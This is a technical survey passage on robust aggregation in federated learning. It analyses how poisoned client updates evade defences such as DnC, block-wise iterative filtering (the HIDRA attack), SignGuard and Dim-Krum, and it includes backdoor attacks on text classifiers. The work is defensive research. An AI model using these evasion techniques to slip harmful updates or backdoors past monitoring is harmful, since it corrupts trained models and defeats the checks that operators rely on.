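The server keeps 40 clients, and the aggregate moves by $(10-k)\,a/40$, which is at most $L\sqrt{k(10-k)}/40$. This bound is largest with five decoys, where it equals $L/8$. With $L$ = 1,000σ that is 125σ, about 50% more than the 82σ of the scale search. In practice the attackers would get less, because the top direction becomes a mixture when both groups contribute equally.

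Clipping therefore limits the attack's bias to an amount proportional to the clipping bound. A server that allows updates five times the typical length permits a bias of up to 625σ. Tight bounds are easy to set when honest updates have similar lengths, but harder when clients hold very different data or when running statistics dominate the length, as Jin and colleagues found with ResNet18. Clipping has no effect on the scale search, whose malicious updates are shorter than most honest ones.

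### When honest clients take the decoy's place

On non-iid data the attackers may not need a decoy, because the benign updates already spread out along other directions. Suppose the 40 benign clients form two equal groups, for instance people who write in two different styles, whose updates lie a distance $G$ from the benign average on opposite sides. Their squared scatter along that line is $40G^2$. Ten identical malicious updates at a distance $\Delta$ from that average in a perpendicular direction contribute about $8\Delta^2$. The top direction therefore separates the two styles until $\Delta$ reaches about 2.2$G$, and until then the malicious updates score close to zero.

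With $G$ = 1,000σ, the attackers can shift their updates by about 2,200σ. In the iid case they can shift them by only 328σ, even though benign updates lie just as far from the centre. The limit is higher with two groups because the differences between them lie along one line and add up, whereas iid noise points in a different direction for each client.

The sample size does not affect this if the group difference and the perturbation both spread over all coordinates. Recomputing the top direction helps much less than it did against the decoy, because the server would first remove honest clients from one of the groups. A strong rule that stops when the variance is normal would have to treat a variance of about $G^2$ as normal, which leaves room for a perturbation proportional to $G$.

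The FEMNIST handwriting results in the 2021 paper fit this explanation. When the attackers knew the benign updates, Min-Sum did far more damage against DnC than Min-Max did, even though Min-Max moves its updates further from the benign ones. DnC presumably caught the larger shift and missed the smaller one, which was still large enough to destroy the model.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried to make the updates more alike by resampling, which replaces them with averages of a few randomly chosen ones, but this generally made the defence worse. Against attackers who did not know the benign updates, DnC's largest loss rose from 12.7 points to 79.1. Only Min-Sum with known updates became clearly weaker, as the loss it caused fell from 79.3 points to 45.9. Resampling probably failed in general because averaging spreads the malicious updates across more of DnC's inputs. If 20% of clients are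 malicious and the server averages pairs, 36% of the pairs contain at least one malicious update, but DnC still drops only 20% of its inputs.

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues shows another problem that non-iid data causes for DnC. It includes data-poisoning attacks on MNIST, most of which aim to plant a backdoor or change particular answers without lowering overall accuracy. When clients had uneven mixes of classes and sent one gradient per round, plain averaging kept an average accuracy of 94.7% under these attacks, but DnC only 75.2%. On iid data the two were close, at 95.2% and 93.6%. The attacks are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 20 points, since plain averaging included every malicious update. More likely, DnC kept dropping the clients with unusual classes, so the model never learned those classes properly.

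### Independent measurements

Three groups other than its inventors have tested DnC itself, and their results seem to disagree. DnC failed against Jin and colleagues' altered kernels and against the decoy, but in Zhang and colleagues' results it looks like one of the best defences available. Its accuracy under model poisoning was 83.3% on MNIST and 69.8% on CIFAR10, averaged over iid and non-iid data and over short and long local training. Only FLTrust did better, with 92.0% and 72.0%, but it needs a small set of clean data on the server. On iid CIFAR10 with one gradient per round, DnC's accuracy was 75.2% under attack, while the average across defences without any attack was 74.7%, so none of the eight attacks can have done DnC much harm.

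This doesn't contradict Choudhary and colleagues, because none of those eight attacks uses a decoy. In several of them, the malicious clients all shift in the same direction, which is the case DnC handles best on iid data. In another, each malicious client sends a different vector of random Gaussian noise. These vectors have nearly the same length, so the top direction becomes a mixture of them and most or all of the malicious clients score high together. The decoy attack works because one malicious update is far longer than the rest.

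Jin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, as the benchmark did, but their attack exploited a few sensitive weights and their sample was unusually small. The benchmark paper omits DnC's settings, so the papers alone don't show how much of the gap between the two ResNet18 results comes from the sample size and how much from the attack. The attack probably matters more, because DnC failed even when Jin and colleagues altered so many weights that every sample must have included some of them.

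For non-iid data, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported in 2021 that DnC withstood every attacker who could not see the benign updates, but in the benchmark it did barely better than plain averaging on CIFAR10. What the attackers knew explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues class six of their eight attacks as relying on information from other clients, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had already found that DnC fails on FEMNIST against attackers who know the benign updates. Uneven data help such attackers in general. On MNIST with one gradient per round, average accuracy over all the tested defences under either Min-Max or Min-Sum was about 87% when the data were iid, and 26% to 28% when they were not.

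How DnC compares with other defences also depends on the training schedule. When clients trained for longer before reporting, DnC did best of all the defences on the same uneven CIFAR10 data. With one gradient per round, clipping every update and averaging gave 63.5%, about 11 points more than DnC. But on uneven MNIST data, clipping gave 61.8%, about 4 points less than DnC. These figures are averages over eight attacks, one of which only copies an honest update, so a defence can collapse under one or two of the others without the average showing it.

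*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also reports results under DnC's name, but they are not evidence about DnC. It tests two rules, "DnC-PMF" and "DnC-Cluster", which project updates into a subspace and then either filter them by the size of the projection or sort them into clusters. Neither rule appears in the 2021 paper, and *SpectralKrum* mentions no coordinate sample or number of passes.

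Their steering attack is still relevant to how spectral defences fail. The attacker uses the models the server has broadcast to estimate the subspace in which training usually moves. They then split a harmful direction into parts inside and outside this subspace, scale the outside part to a length that honest updates also reach, and send the sum. The attack had mixed results even against the rules they tested. On very uneven CIFAR10 data with two malicious clients out of ten per round, accuracy averaged over all training rounds fell from 46.5% to 24.7% with the clustering rule, but only from 51.6% to 51.1% with the filtering rule.

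DnC computes a new direction from each round's updates, so several malicious clients could not hide a large shared shift by making it agree with past rounds. They would have to keep the shift smaller than the current differences between honest clients, which are largest when the data are non-iid.

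## Inspecting all coordinates in separate blocks

Strong robust aggregators recompute the top direction after every removal, so a decoy update cannot shield other malicious updates as it can against DnC. Their guarantees assume that the server can compute the variance of whole updates. Zhu and colleagues found this impractical for a neural network, so in their tests they split each layer into blocks of 1,000 coordinates and ran the aggregator on each block separately. The server then checks every coordinate but never compares one block with another. Choudhary and colleagues designed their main attack, HIDRA, to exploit this lack of comparison between blocks.

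### Filtering until the variance is normal

Most strong rules use iterative filtering, which is spectral filtering with a fixed threshold ξ. In each pass the server finds the top direction and the variance along it. If that variance is at most ξ, the server stops and outputs the average, and otherwise it removes or down-weights the outliers and tries again. When benign updates have a variance of at most σ² in any direction, ξ is usually √20σ² or 9σ². (If ξ were close to σ², the server would discard many honest updates.)

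Choudhary and colleagues' Filtering rule multiplies each client's weight by $1 - s_i/s_{\max}$, where $s_i$ is the client's outlier score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score, so the worst outlier loses all its weight and clients with low scores lose little. A second rule, No-Regret, lowers the weights in smaller steps and caps each client's weight. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version that removes each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the average along the top direction. All versions stop after at most $2m$ passes.

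The five-client decoy example shows why the server needs repeated passes. The three benign updates have a variance of 0.67, and the threshold is √20 times that, or about 3. In the first pass, the variance is about 1,600, and the decoy loses all its weight while the other four clients keep 93% to 94% of theirs. The top direction then points to the accomplice, with a variance of about 19, so the accomplice loses its weight in the second pass. In the third pass, the variance is 0.67, which is below the threshold, so the server stops. The aggregate is within 0.01 of the benign average, whereas with DnC it was 3.3 away.

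The resulting bias doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. Suppose the server has stopped, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining updates are malicious, with an average at distance $D$ from the benign one. As in the proof of DnC's lemma, this gap alone adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ along the line between the two averages. The total is at most ξ, so

$$\text{bias} = \varepsilon D \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,\xi}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

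With 20% malicious clients and $\xi = \sqrt{20}\,\sigma^2$, malicious updates can add an error of about $1.06\sigma$, regardless of how many coordinates the update has. Honest updates that the filter removed by mistake can add an error of the same order, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$. Setting $\xi$ this way requires an estimate of $\sigma^2$, but Lee and colleagues point out that the server may have no clean training run from which to estimate it.

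### Just inside the threshold in every block

HIDRA makes the bias in each block almost as large as this bound allows. All malicious clients send the same vector, placed at distance $D$ from the benign average in the direction opposite to the benign mean. They choose $D$ so that the variance along this line just reaches ξ. The benign clients contribute $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$ and the gap contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$. Choudhary and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which counts the benign part as if all $n$ clients contributed to it:

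$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\xi-\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}}, \qquad \text{bias} = \varepsilon D = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac{\xi-\sigma^2}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)^2}} .$$

In every other direction the shift has a smaller component and the benign variance is still at most σ², so no direction exceeds the threshold. The filter stops in its first pass and averages all the malicious updates with the rest.

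Pushing against the benign mean makes the aggregate shorter, so the model learns less from each round. An attacker with another goal could choose another direction.

On a single block the attack achieves only what the theory permits. But if the server cuts the update into $c$ blocks ($c$ here is not DnC's filtering fraction), the attacker can do the same in each of them. The blocks have no coordinates in common, so their squared biases add up. With equal blocks and one threshold, the total bias is $\sqrt{c}$ times the bias of one block, and therefore of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon c}$. With 20% malicious clients and ξ = √20σ², or about 4.5σ², the figures are:

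| | 1 block | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of malicious updates from the benign average | 4.5σ | 144σ |
| Bias of the aggregate | 0.91σ | 29σ |
| Variance added along the attack's direction in the whole update | 3.3σ² | 3,300σ² |

The bias grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, about 32. A filter that applied the same threshold to the whole update would measure a variance more than 700 times that threshold. The block-wise filters detect nothing because each measures only the 3.3σ² in its own block plus the benign variance.

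Zhu and colleagues partly foresaw this problem, saying that splitting the coordinates into $K$ groups raises the amount of data needed by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. That estimate looks too low, because if the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, then at the rates they proved, compensating takes $K$ times as much data.

### What HIDRA did to trained models

Before HIDRA, the block-wise rules had performed very well. Zhu and colleagues tested them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Filtering and No-Regret did consistently well against six attacks, including three backdoor attacks, while every other rule failed against at least one.

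Choudhary and colleagues reused the block size, the thresholds and the malicious fraction, and added CIFAR10. Their clients held iid data and trained small convolutional networks, with about 320,000 coordinates (320 blocks) for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1.7 million (1,700 blocks) for CIFAR10. At the tenth round of training, the measured bias matched the formula almost exactly and grew with the square root of the number of coordinates.

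The table gives the attack impact in percentage points. With partial knowledge, the attacker cannot see the benign updates. In both cases the attacker knows the threshold.

| Defence | Attacker's knowledge | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | full | 87 | 70 | 62 |
| Filtering | partial | 86 | 65 | 26 |
| No-Regret | full | 87 | 70 | not run |

No-Regret would have taken several days for one CIFAR10 model. A third strong rule, based on sums of squares, was impractical for more than ten coordinates. With partial knowledge, No-Regret and Filtering gave similar results.

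In several cases accuracy fell from above 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5 points in the same setting. On MNIST it fell from 94% to 7%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. This can happen because the bias has a fixed size, and wherever it exceeds the benign mean, the aggregate points backwards and training increases the loss. Shortening the updates can't explain the MNIST result, since a model that learns nothing should stay near 10%.

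In the 20 rounds that Choudhary and colleagues tried, the filter removed every malicious update from one of the earlier attacks, which was designed against the trimmed mean, so the bias was zero. However, the filter removed the updates one at a time and had to find a new top direction after each removal, which made training too slow to finish. An attacker can therefore hold up the server even if the filter catches every malicious update.

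HIDRA also works with fewer malicious clients. With 5% of clients malicious, Fashion-MNIST lost 74 points. With 10%, CIFAR10 lost over 20, and the steepest fall on MNIST and CIFAR10 came between 10% and 20%. Lee and colleagues state the guarantee for malicious fractions below 1/12. Since 5% is well below that limit, the failure on Fashion-MNIST comes from the splitting rather than the number of attackers.

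In comments printed with the paper, the conference reviewers objected that the evaluation used a single architecture and that the paper proposed no countermeasure. Choudhary and colleagues left both points to future work. The evaluation therefore leaves open how much accuracy a larger network would lose, though the formula for the bias does not depend on the architecture. They also did not test non-iid data. They concede that HIDRA is not stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect it. Two of them, Kolluri and Saxena, later worked with Lee on a filter that has no fixed threshold.

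### How much the splitting costs

The factor of 32 rests on the assumption that benign updates vary as much along the top direction of one block as along the top direction of the whole update. This isn't true when there are few clients. Suppose 100 clients send updates with independent noise of variance σ² in each of a million coordinates. Chance alone produces a variance of about 17σ² along the top direction of a block of 1,000 coordinates, and about 10,200σ² along the top direction of the whole update. The server has to set its thresholds above these values or it will filter out honest clients.

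If the server sets each block's threshold at √20 times the chance value, HIDRA produces a bias of about 120σ against the blocks, compared with about 92σ against the whole update. Splitting therefore increases the bias by a factor of only 1.3, because 100 clients are too few for the filter on the whole update to be precise.

Splitting also does little harm if benign updates differ mainly along one direction that is spread evenly across all 1,000 blocks. Each block then contains a thousandth of the benign variance. If the server sets each block's threshold in proportion, the thresholds add up to the one it would use for the whole update, so it loses nothing by splitting.

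Zhu and colleagues used one threshold for all blocks, based on an upper limit for the benign variance. In a block where honest updates vary much less than this limit, the attacker can add more bias than a threshold fitted to that block would allow. Choudhary and colleagues argue that separate thresholds would not help, because the attacker could apply the formula to each block's own threshold. The attack would still work, but with a smaller bias, and they did not measure how much smaller. Some of the accuracy lost in their experiments may therefore come from the common threshold.

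Blocks protect well against the concentrated perturbations that get past DnC. In the earlier example with a hundred altered coordinates, the aggregate moved by 250σ in total whenever DnC's sample missed them. A block-wise filter would detect a shift of 100σ in any block. If the hundred coordinates lie in a hundred different blocks, the higher thresholds above let the attacker bias each block by about 4σ, or roughly 40σ in total.

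Inspecting all coordinates in separate blocks covers those that sampling would miss, but does not check the combined change across blocks. An attacker can make only a small change in each block, but can change all the blocks at once. Unlike an attack on DnC that depends on which coordinates are sampled, this attack works in every round.

### Combining the blocks' scores

The server could instead use the blocks to judge each client's whole update. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a method, called GAS, for non-iid data. The server divides the coordinates at random into blocks and runs an existing robust rule on each one. A client's score is the distance between its update and the rule's output in each block, summed over all blocks. The server drops the $m$ clients with the highest scores and averages the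 full updates of the rest.

Liu and colleagues combined GAS with six rules, including DnC. They tested these combinations on CIFAR10 with 50 clients and on FEMNIST with handwriting from 3,597 writers. In both tests, 20% of clients were malicious. The table shows accuracy on non-iid data.

| Data and rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Multi-Krum alone | 37.0 | 39.1 | 23.7 |
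| CIFAR10, Multi-Krum with GAS | 55.7 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR10, DnC alone | 61.1 | 60.4 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR10, DnC with GAS | 61.9 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum alone | 44.6 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum with GAS | 74.8 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| FEMNIST, DnC alone | 78.5 | 8.3 | 74.2 |
| FEMNIST, DnC with GAS | 82.5 | 74.4 | 75.4 |

GAS helped Multi-Krum in every test. It made little difference to DnC on CIFAR10, but on FEMNIST it prevented DnC from collapsing under two attacks, Min-Max and BitFlip. Under BitFlip, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 84.7%. The relative strength of Min-Max and Min-Sum against DnC on FEMNIST was the reverse of that in the 2021 tests, so which attack breaks DnC on this dataset seems to depend on details of the set-up.

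The number of blocks also affects accuracy. On a network with 2.5 million coordinates, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, Multi-Krum with GAS reached 55.1% with 100 blocks, 63.9% with 10,000, and 57.7% with one block per coordinate.

HIDRA is not among the six attacks in these tests, but we can estimate its effect. Suppose the million-coordinate example has 1,000 blocks and 100 clients, 20 of them attackers who send HIDRA's identical updates. In each block, the malicious piece lies 4.5σ from the benign average, while an honest piece lies about 32σ away because it contains the noise of 1,000 coordinates. If the reference point is close to the benign average, the malicious clients get much lower scores than the honest ones. GAS then drops 20 honest clients and keeps all the attackers, and the aggregate moves by 36σ, compared with 29σ under block-wise filtering. The attackers could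 move almost 32σ from the benign average in each block before their scores matched those of honest clients.

GAS does better if the malicious clients add the same shift to honestly trained updates. The shift then increases their distance in each block by only about 0.3σ, less than the chance differences between honest clients. Summed over 1,000 blocks, however, it raises their scores by about 325σ, while honest scores typically differ from their average by only about 22σ, so the server would identify all the attackers. Adding the scores therefore recovers evidence that separate filters miss, but an attacker can avoid this by leaving out the noise that comes from honest training.

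GAS doesn't close the gap, because it sums distances and ignores directions. Twenty clients who all deviate in the same direction get the same scores as twenty who deviate equally far in unrelated directions, although only the first group can move the average much. Liu and colleagues' convergence bound has a similar limit. With 40 honest clients, using many blocks reduces one factor in the squared error from 42 to about 1, but the bound is still proportional to the squared differences between honest updates over all coordinates, which, as they note, grow with $d$.

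## Other rules that use only some coordinates

GAS and the block-wise filters use every coordinate. Like DnC, SignGuard and Dim-Krum evaluate clients on a small part of each update and then average the full updates. RoSDHB and SparseFed also work with a small part at a time, but they update the model using only entries that the server has selected.

### Counting signs on a tenth of the coordinates

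Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, designed SignGuard after studying the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which lowers every coordinate by a small multiple of its standard deviation. A coordinate's standard deviation across honest updates is usually larger than the size of its average, so a small shift changes the sign of many averages. Suppose the benign average is 0.1σ in half the coordinates and −0.1σ in the rest. An honest update then has nearly as many positive entries as negative ones, because the noise is much larger than the average. If the attacker subtracts 0.3σ from the benign average, every entry of the malicious update is negative.

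The server runs two filters on the updates it receives. For the length filter, it finds the median length $M$ and keeps updates between 0.1 and 3 times as long. For the sign filter, it draws 10% of the coordinates at random and computes each client's shares of positive, zero and negative entries. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar shares, and the server keeps the largest group. It then takes the set $I$ of clients that pass both filters, shortens any update longer than $M$, and averages all the coordinates:

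$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} u_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{M}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right).$$

Unlike DnC, SignGuard does not need to know the number of malicious clients.

The sign filter loses almost no accuracy by sampling. With a million coordinates, a 10% sample gives the share of positive entries to within about 0.16 percentage points. But altering a hundred entries changes that share by at most 0.01 points, so the filter would miss the change even if it counted every sign. Suppose ten of 50 clients train honestly and then add 100σ to the same hundred entries. If noise makes up most of an honest update's length, their updates are about 1.4 times the median length and pass. After clipping, the aggregate moves by about 14σ in each altered coordinate, in every round. The same attack on DnC with a 1% sample would move it by about 20σ, but only in the 37% of draws that miss the altered entries.

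Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, on iid data. The table shows the best accuracy a ResNet18 reached on CIFAR10 during training. Plain averaging reached 93.2% without an attack.

| Rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | ByzMean | Reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55.9 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 79.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 42.6 | 21.2 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 92.4 |
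| DnC | 47.4 | 52.9 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 84.8 |
| SignGuard | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 |

SignGuard's weakest result came when malicious clients reversed their honest updates. Reversal swaps the shares of positive and negative coordinates, which were nearly equal in this network. The filters let through 39% of the malicious updates and only 69% of the honest ones. A variant that also compares the updates' directions let through 10% of the malicious updates and reached 92.5%. An attacker who knows the plain rule could probably do more damage with a larger perturbation that pushes half the coordinates up and half down.

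In ByzMean, an attack introduced by Xu and colleagues, half the malicious clients send a harmful vector, and the other half send whatever makes the average of all updates equal to that vector. With five clients in each half, the second group's updates must be nine times as far from the benign average as the first group's, in the same direction. The first group then sits exactly on the overall average, so its outlier score in DnC is zero whichever coordinates the server samples. DnC removes the five distant clients and five honest ones to meet its quota of ten. This explains how malicious clients survive, but they would move the aggregate by only an eighth of the first group's perturbation, which seems too little to reduce accuracy to 36.6%. It is unclear why DnC did so much worse here than in its inventors' tests or the 2025 benchmark, including under attacks that all three used.

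### Distances where two clients differ most

*Dim-Krum* (Zhang, Su and Sun, 2022) studies backdoors in text classifiers, where the trigger is a rare word, a sentence or a grammatical pattern. Zhang, Su and Sun found that these backdoors are harder to detect than those in image models because they change the update less, relative to the ordinary differences between clients. When they measured a trigger-word attack, the malicious client's summed distance to its neighbours was below the median, so Krum would rank it as more typical than most honest clients.

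Dim-Krum measures the distance between two clients as the average absolute difference over the 0.1% of coordinates where they differ most. In the million-coordinate example, suppose a malicious client trains honestly and then adds 10σ to thirty entries. This increases its distance from an honest client over the whole update by about 0.07%, which is no more than the typical chance variation. Over the thousand largest differences, it raises the average from about 5.03σ to 5.19σ, an increase ten times the typical chance variation. A random 1% sample of coordinates would miss all thirty entries 74% of the time.

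The server still has to read both full updates to find where they differ most, so Dim-Krum leaves no unsampled coordinates for an attacker to exploit, but it also saves no computation. For each client, the server sums the distances to its nearest neighbours and adds 0.9 times the total stored from the previous round. It picks the client with the lowest result and averages the full updates of that client and its neighbours (six of the ten clients in the tests). After every round except the last, it also adds random noise to each coordinate, five times as large as the spread of the selected updates in that coordinate.

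The tests used four datasets of reviews and news articles, with one malicious client out of ten. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in per cent.

| Backdoor | Plain average | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, changing only its representation | 99.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Trigger word, ordinary training | 99.2 | 64.2 | 15.3 |
| Trigger sentence | 100.0 | 97.5 | 22.2 |
| Grammatical pattern | 78.8 | 41.6 | 22.9 |

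Accuracy on ordinary text averaged 84.6% with Dim-Krum and 86.7% with plain averaging. With the trigger sentence, the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time when Dim-Krum used all coordinates, 48% when it used 1% and about 20% when it used 0.1% or less. But the backdoor worked 64% of the time without the added noise and 53% without the stored distances, so the choice of coordinates explains only part of the improvement. Results also varied widely between runs, because the backdoor mostly fails when the server identifies the malicious client and mostly works when it does not. On non-iid data, the backdoor's average success rate rose to 57% with Dim-Krum, compared with 70% with Krum.

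Zhang, Su and Sun also tried adaptive attacks. They froze the trigger word's representation during training, penalised large weight changes, or limited each change relative to the model's recent movement in that coordinate. The backdoors worked 13% to 18% of the time, about as often as without these measures. The researchers suggest that large changes are easy to detect and that the noise overwhelms small ones. They ran these tests only on trigger words, although the trigger sentence was harder to stop.

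Dim-Krum's focus on large differences does not help against a spread perturbation. Suppose several malicious clients send the benign centre plus 0.5σ in every coordinate, with no noise. The thousand largest coordinate differences between a malicious update and an honest one average about 3.9σ, compared with 5.0σ between two honest updates. As with Krum, the malicious clients look more typical than the honest ones.

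### One random mask for all clients

*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoSDHB, which reduces how much clients upload. In every round the server broadcasts the model and a mask that selects $k$ coordinates at random, and each client sends only those $k$ entries. The server multiplies them by $d/k$ to compensate for the rounds in which the mask omits a coordinate. It then updates a running average for each client (its momentum) and combines these averages with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

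The earlier example with six coordinates shows how this differs from DnC. Client E wanted to send 9 in coordinate 6, where the honest clients sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. This comparison leaves out the multiplication and the running averages, and assumes the server uses the median. If the mask contains coordinates 1 and 2, E cannot send the 9, because the server accepts only two numbers. If the mask includes coordinate 6, the server compares the 9 with the honest values and takes 1.0. With DnC, a sample of coordinates 1 and 2 let the 9 through and produced 3.0.

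The running averages contain entries from earlier masks, but the robust rule checks those too, so the averages do not reopen this gap. Unlike DnC's sample, the mask does not have to be secret. A malicious client that knows the mask can put its whole perturbation into the $k$ selected coordinates, but the robust rule checks all of them. The client can still exploit weaknesses in that rule, for example by shifting every selected entry slightly to mislead the median.

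The price is slower learning. With a 1% mask, the server receives a new value for each coordinate about once in a hundred rounds, and multiplies it by 100. This keeps the update correct on average but introduces an error whose expected squared size is

$$\left(\frac{d}{k}-1\right)\lVert u_i\rVert^2 ,$$

or 99 times the squared length of the update. The running average smooths out this error, but it also makes the server slower to respond to new gradients. RoSDHB doesn't save much computation on the server either, because the robust rule works on running averages with all $d$ coordinates.

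All clients have to use the same mask. Suppose two honest clients have identical updates, with a 1 in each of the six coordinates. If one sends coordinates 1 and 2 and the other sends 3 and 4, the server reconstructs (3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0). Such large artificial differences between honest clients could hide a malicious update. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) gives an error bound for a related method. Letting each client choose its own coordinates multiplies one term of that bound by $d/k$, which is 100 for a 1% mask, while a shared choice leaves the term at the order it has without compression.

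In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026), each client instead sends only the largest entries of its momentum update, and the server again applies a robust rule. The paper argues that this helps expose malicious clients that send dense vectors, but a malicious client can easily send a sparse one.

### Applying only the largest entries

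SparseFed uses the updates to determine which model coordinates change. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) designed it for large networks of phones, where each device may take part only once. The server clips every update to a fixed length, averages the clipped updates and adds the average to a stored vector. It applies only the $k$ largest entries of that vector to the model, resets those entries to zero and keeps the rest for later rounds.

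In the six-coordinate example, this selection favours the attacker. Suppose the clipping length is 2.6, slightly longer than any honest update. Clipping reduces E's 9 to about 2.5, so the average is 1.3 in coordinate 6 and about 0.86 elsewhere. If $k$ is 1, the server applies only the 1.3, although the honest average in that coordinate is 1.0. Clipping is essential because E could otherwise send 900. When Panda and colleagues left it out, the attackers changed the model's answer on every image they targeted.

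Because of the stored vector, the server also postpones small entries instead of discarding them. If attackers push a coordinate slightly in every round and honest clients don't push back, the total grows until the server applies it. Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack described in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey, looks well suited to this because it changes only coordinates that honest clients rarely update. Panda and colleagues tested the opposite approach, in which the attacker knew which coordinates the server was about to change and restricted the malicious update to them, but this gained the attacker almost nothing.

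In the main SparseFed tests, about 100 devices took part in each round, two of them malicious on average, and each device held images from a single class. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify 500 chosen images. On CIFAR10, they succeeded on 100% of these images when the server only clipped updates, 36% with Bulyan and 4.6% with SparseFed. In another table in the paper, also with an average of two attackers per round, the success rate against SparseFed is 26%, so its protection seems to depend on the settings.

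SparseFed's effect on accuracy is larger than the paper's main text suggests. Panda and colleagues write that it costs no more than 1%. Without attackers, however, their network of 6.6 million coordinates reached:

| Rule | Accuracy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0 |
| Clipping only | 88.0 |
| SparseFed, $k$ = 50,000 | 87.0 |
| SparseFed, $k$ = 5,000 | 83.2 |
| SparseFed, $k$ = 1,000 | 79.8 |

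The claim holds only for $k$ = 50,000, and only compared with clipping. The paper gives $k$ for its main attack tests as 1,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, and these settings lead to a loss of 7 to 10 points.

### What the proofs assume

Xu and colleagues prove that training with SignGuard converges if the loss is smooth and honest gradients have bounded noise and bounded differences between clients. But they also assume that SignGuard's output stays within a certain distance of the honest average, which is what a defence is supposed to ensure. The proof does not use the sign counts or the 10% sample.

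For Dim-Krum, Zhang, Su and Sun analyse a single coordinate with Gaussian noise. If a backdoor shifts the coordinate by $\Delta$, the malicious value lies closer to the benign average than an honest value does with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 36% for a shift of σ and about 3% for 3σ, which supports the idea of looking at large changes. They present it as an illustration. It doesn't cover the actual rule, which chooses its coordinates after seeing the updates.

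SparseFed has a bound on how far attackers can move the final model. The bound assumes that each coordinate of the gradient changes by at most $c$ times the change in the model, and that the entries the server leaves out are small in total. Its main factor is $(1+2kc)^{\Lambda}$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of all step sizes. Without sparsification, $d$ replaces $2k$. Panda and colleagues calculate $c$ = 1/4 for a one-layer network. With that value, $k$ = 1,000 and the $\Lambda$ of about 240 from their CIFAR10 tests, the factor has roughly 650 digits. This is far smaller than without sparsification, but still too large for the bound to be useful. The measured distances are better evidence. On CIFAR10, attackers moved the model less than half as far with SparseFed as with clipping alone.

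Gupta and colleagues' convergence theorem for RoSDHB relies on a robustness property that other researchers have proved for rules such as the trimmed mean. It also requires a smooth average loss, a limit on the differences between honest clients, and gradients that each client computes on all its data. The step size can be at most

$$\frac{k}{23{,}200\,d\,L},$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. A 1% mask therefore lowers the permitted step size a hundredfold. At that limit, the theorem also requires a running average that extends over about 190,000 rounds, so its constants are no guide to practical settings. The robustness property is a bound on the ratio $\kappa^{*}$ introduced earlier, so it has the same hidden dependence on $d$.

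## Random subsets of clients

A server can sample clients as well as coordinates. It can collect updates from only some clients in each round, average updates within small random groups before applying a robust rule, or train separate models on different groups of clients and combine the models' predictions by vote.

### When the draw goes badly

Hearing from only some clients saves communication, and a system with millions of phones has no alternative. The risk is a round in which chance fills the draw with malicious clients. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round. On average one of the ten is malicious, but the chance that at least five are is

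$$\sum_{j=5}^{10}\frac{\binom{10}{j}\binom{90}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.067\% .$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is $1-0.99933^{1000}$, or about 49%. One may be enough to ruin the model, since every robust rule needs a benign majority. The risk falls quickly as the server draws more clients:

| Clients drawn per round | Risk over 1,000 rounds, 10 malicious among 100 | Risk over 1,000 rounds, 10% malicious among millions |
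|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 81% |
| 12 | 12% | 42% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 0.7% |

With 100 clients, drawing 21 removes the risk, since ten malicious clients can no longer make up half of the draw.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR10 tests, which drew 10 of 50 clients per round, must have included such draws. With ten malicious clients among the 50, at least half of the draw is malicious in about 1.8% of rounds, or about 22 of the 1,200. These rounds did DnC little harm, presumably because the perturbation was as modest as in the other rounds. But attackers who coordinate can count how many of them the server has drawn, so they could behave honestly until they have a majority and then send enormous updates.

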